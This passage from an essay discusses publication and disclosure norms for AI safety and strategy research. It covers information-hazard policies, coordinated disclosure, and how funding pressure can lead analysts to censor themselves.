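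Existing publication norms mostly concern technical research. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new technical research private by default, though it publishes its strategy proposals, including the draft treaty. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations for publishing AI research responsibly. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) gives priority to developing norms for identifying and sharing hazardous information about AI, but says agreeing on them may take a lot of research.

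*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about information hazards. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Navaie also sees a coordination problem, because researchers who adopt strict rules first may put themselves at a disadvantage. A strategist who admits that a claim is partly a hope may likewise get less attention than one who does not.

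Computer security researchers often tell a company about a flaw in its software and give it time to fix it before they publish. Comparable rules for strategy essays are hard to find, but strategists could borrow this practice. An author who discovers a specific weakness in a data centre could tell its owner first. The practice would not help with an argument about deterrence, which has no effect until the governments on both sides know about it.

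### What silence costs

Norms that discourage publication could make an existing problem worse. According to *No such thing as a free donation*, by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, numerous scholars have found widespread self-censorship and conformism among nuclear weapons policy analysts, as well as lasting gaps between what the field accepts and what the evidence shows.

To investigate whether money was part of the reason, Egeland and Pelopidas examined, partly through interviews, foreign policy think tanks' financial links to companies that work on nuclear weapons and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, their article for general readers, called for more openness about who pays for such work. Interviews can reveal what analysts felt unable to write, but not whether governments would have acted differently if analysts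 had written it.

An analyst who keeps quiet to protect a grant may sincerely believe they are protecting the public, and the gap in the literature looks the same either way. For example, a think tank funded by an AI company could decline to publish doubts about that company's security and call them an information hazard. To guard against this, authors who withhold a text could record their reasons and let someone who does not depend on the same funders review the decision later.
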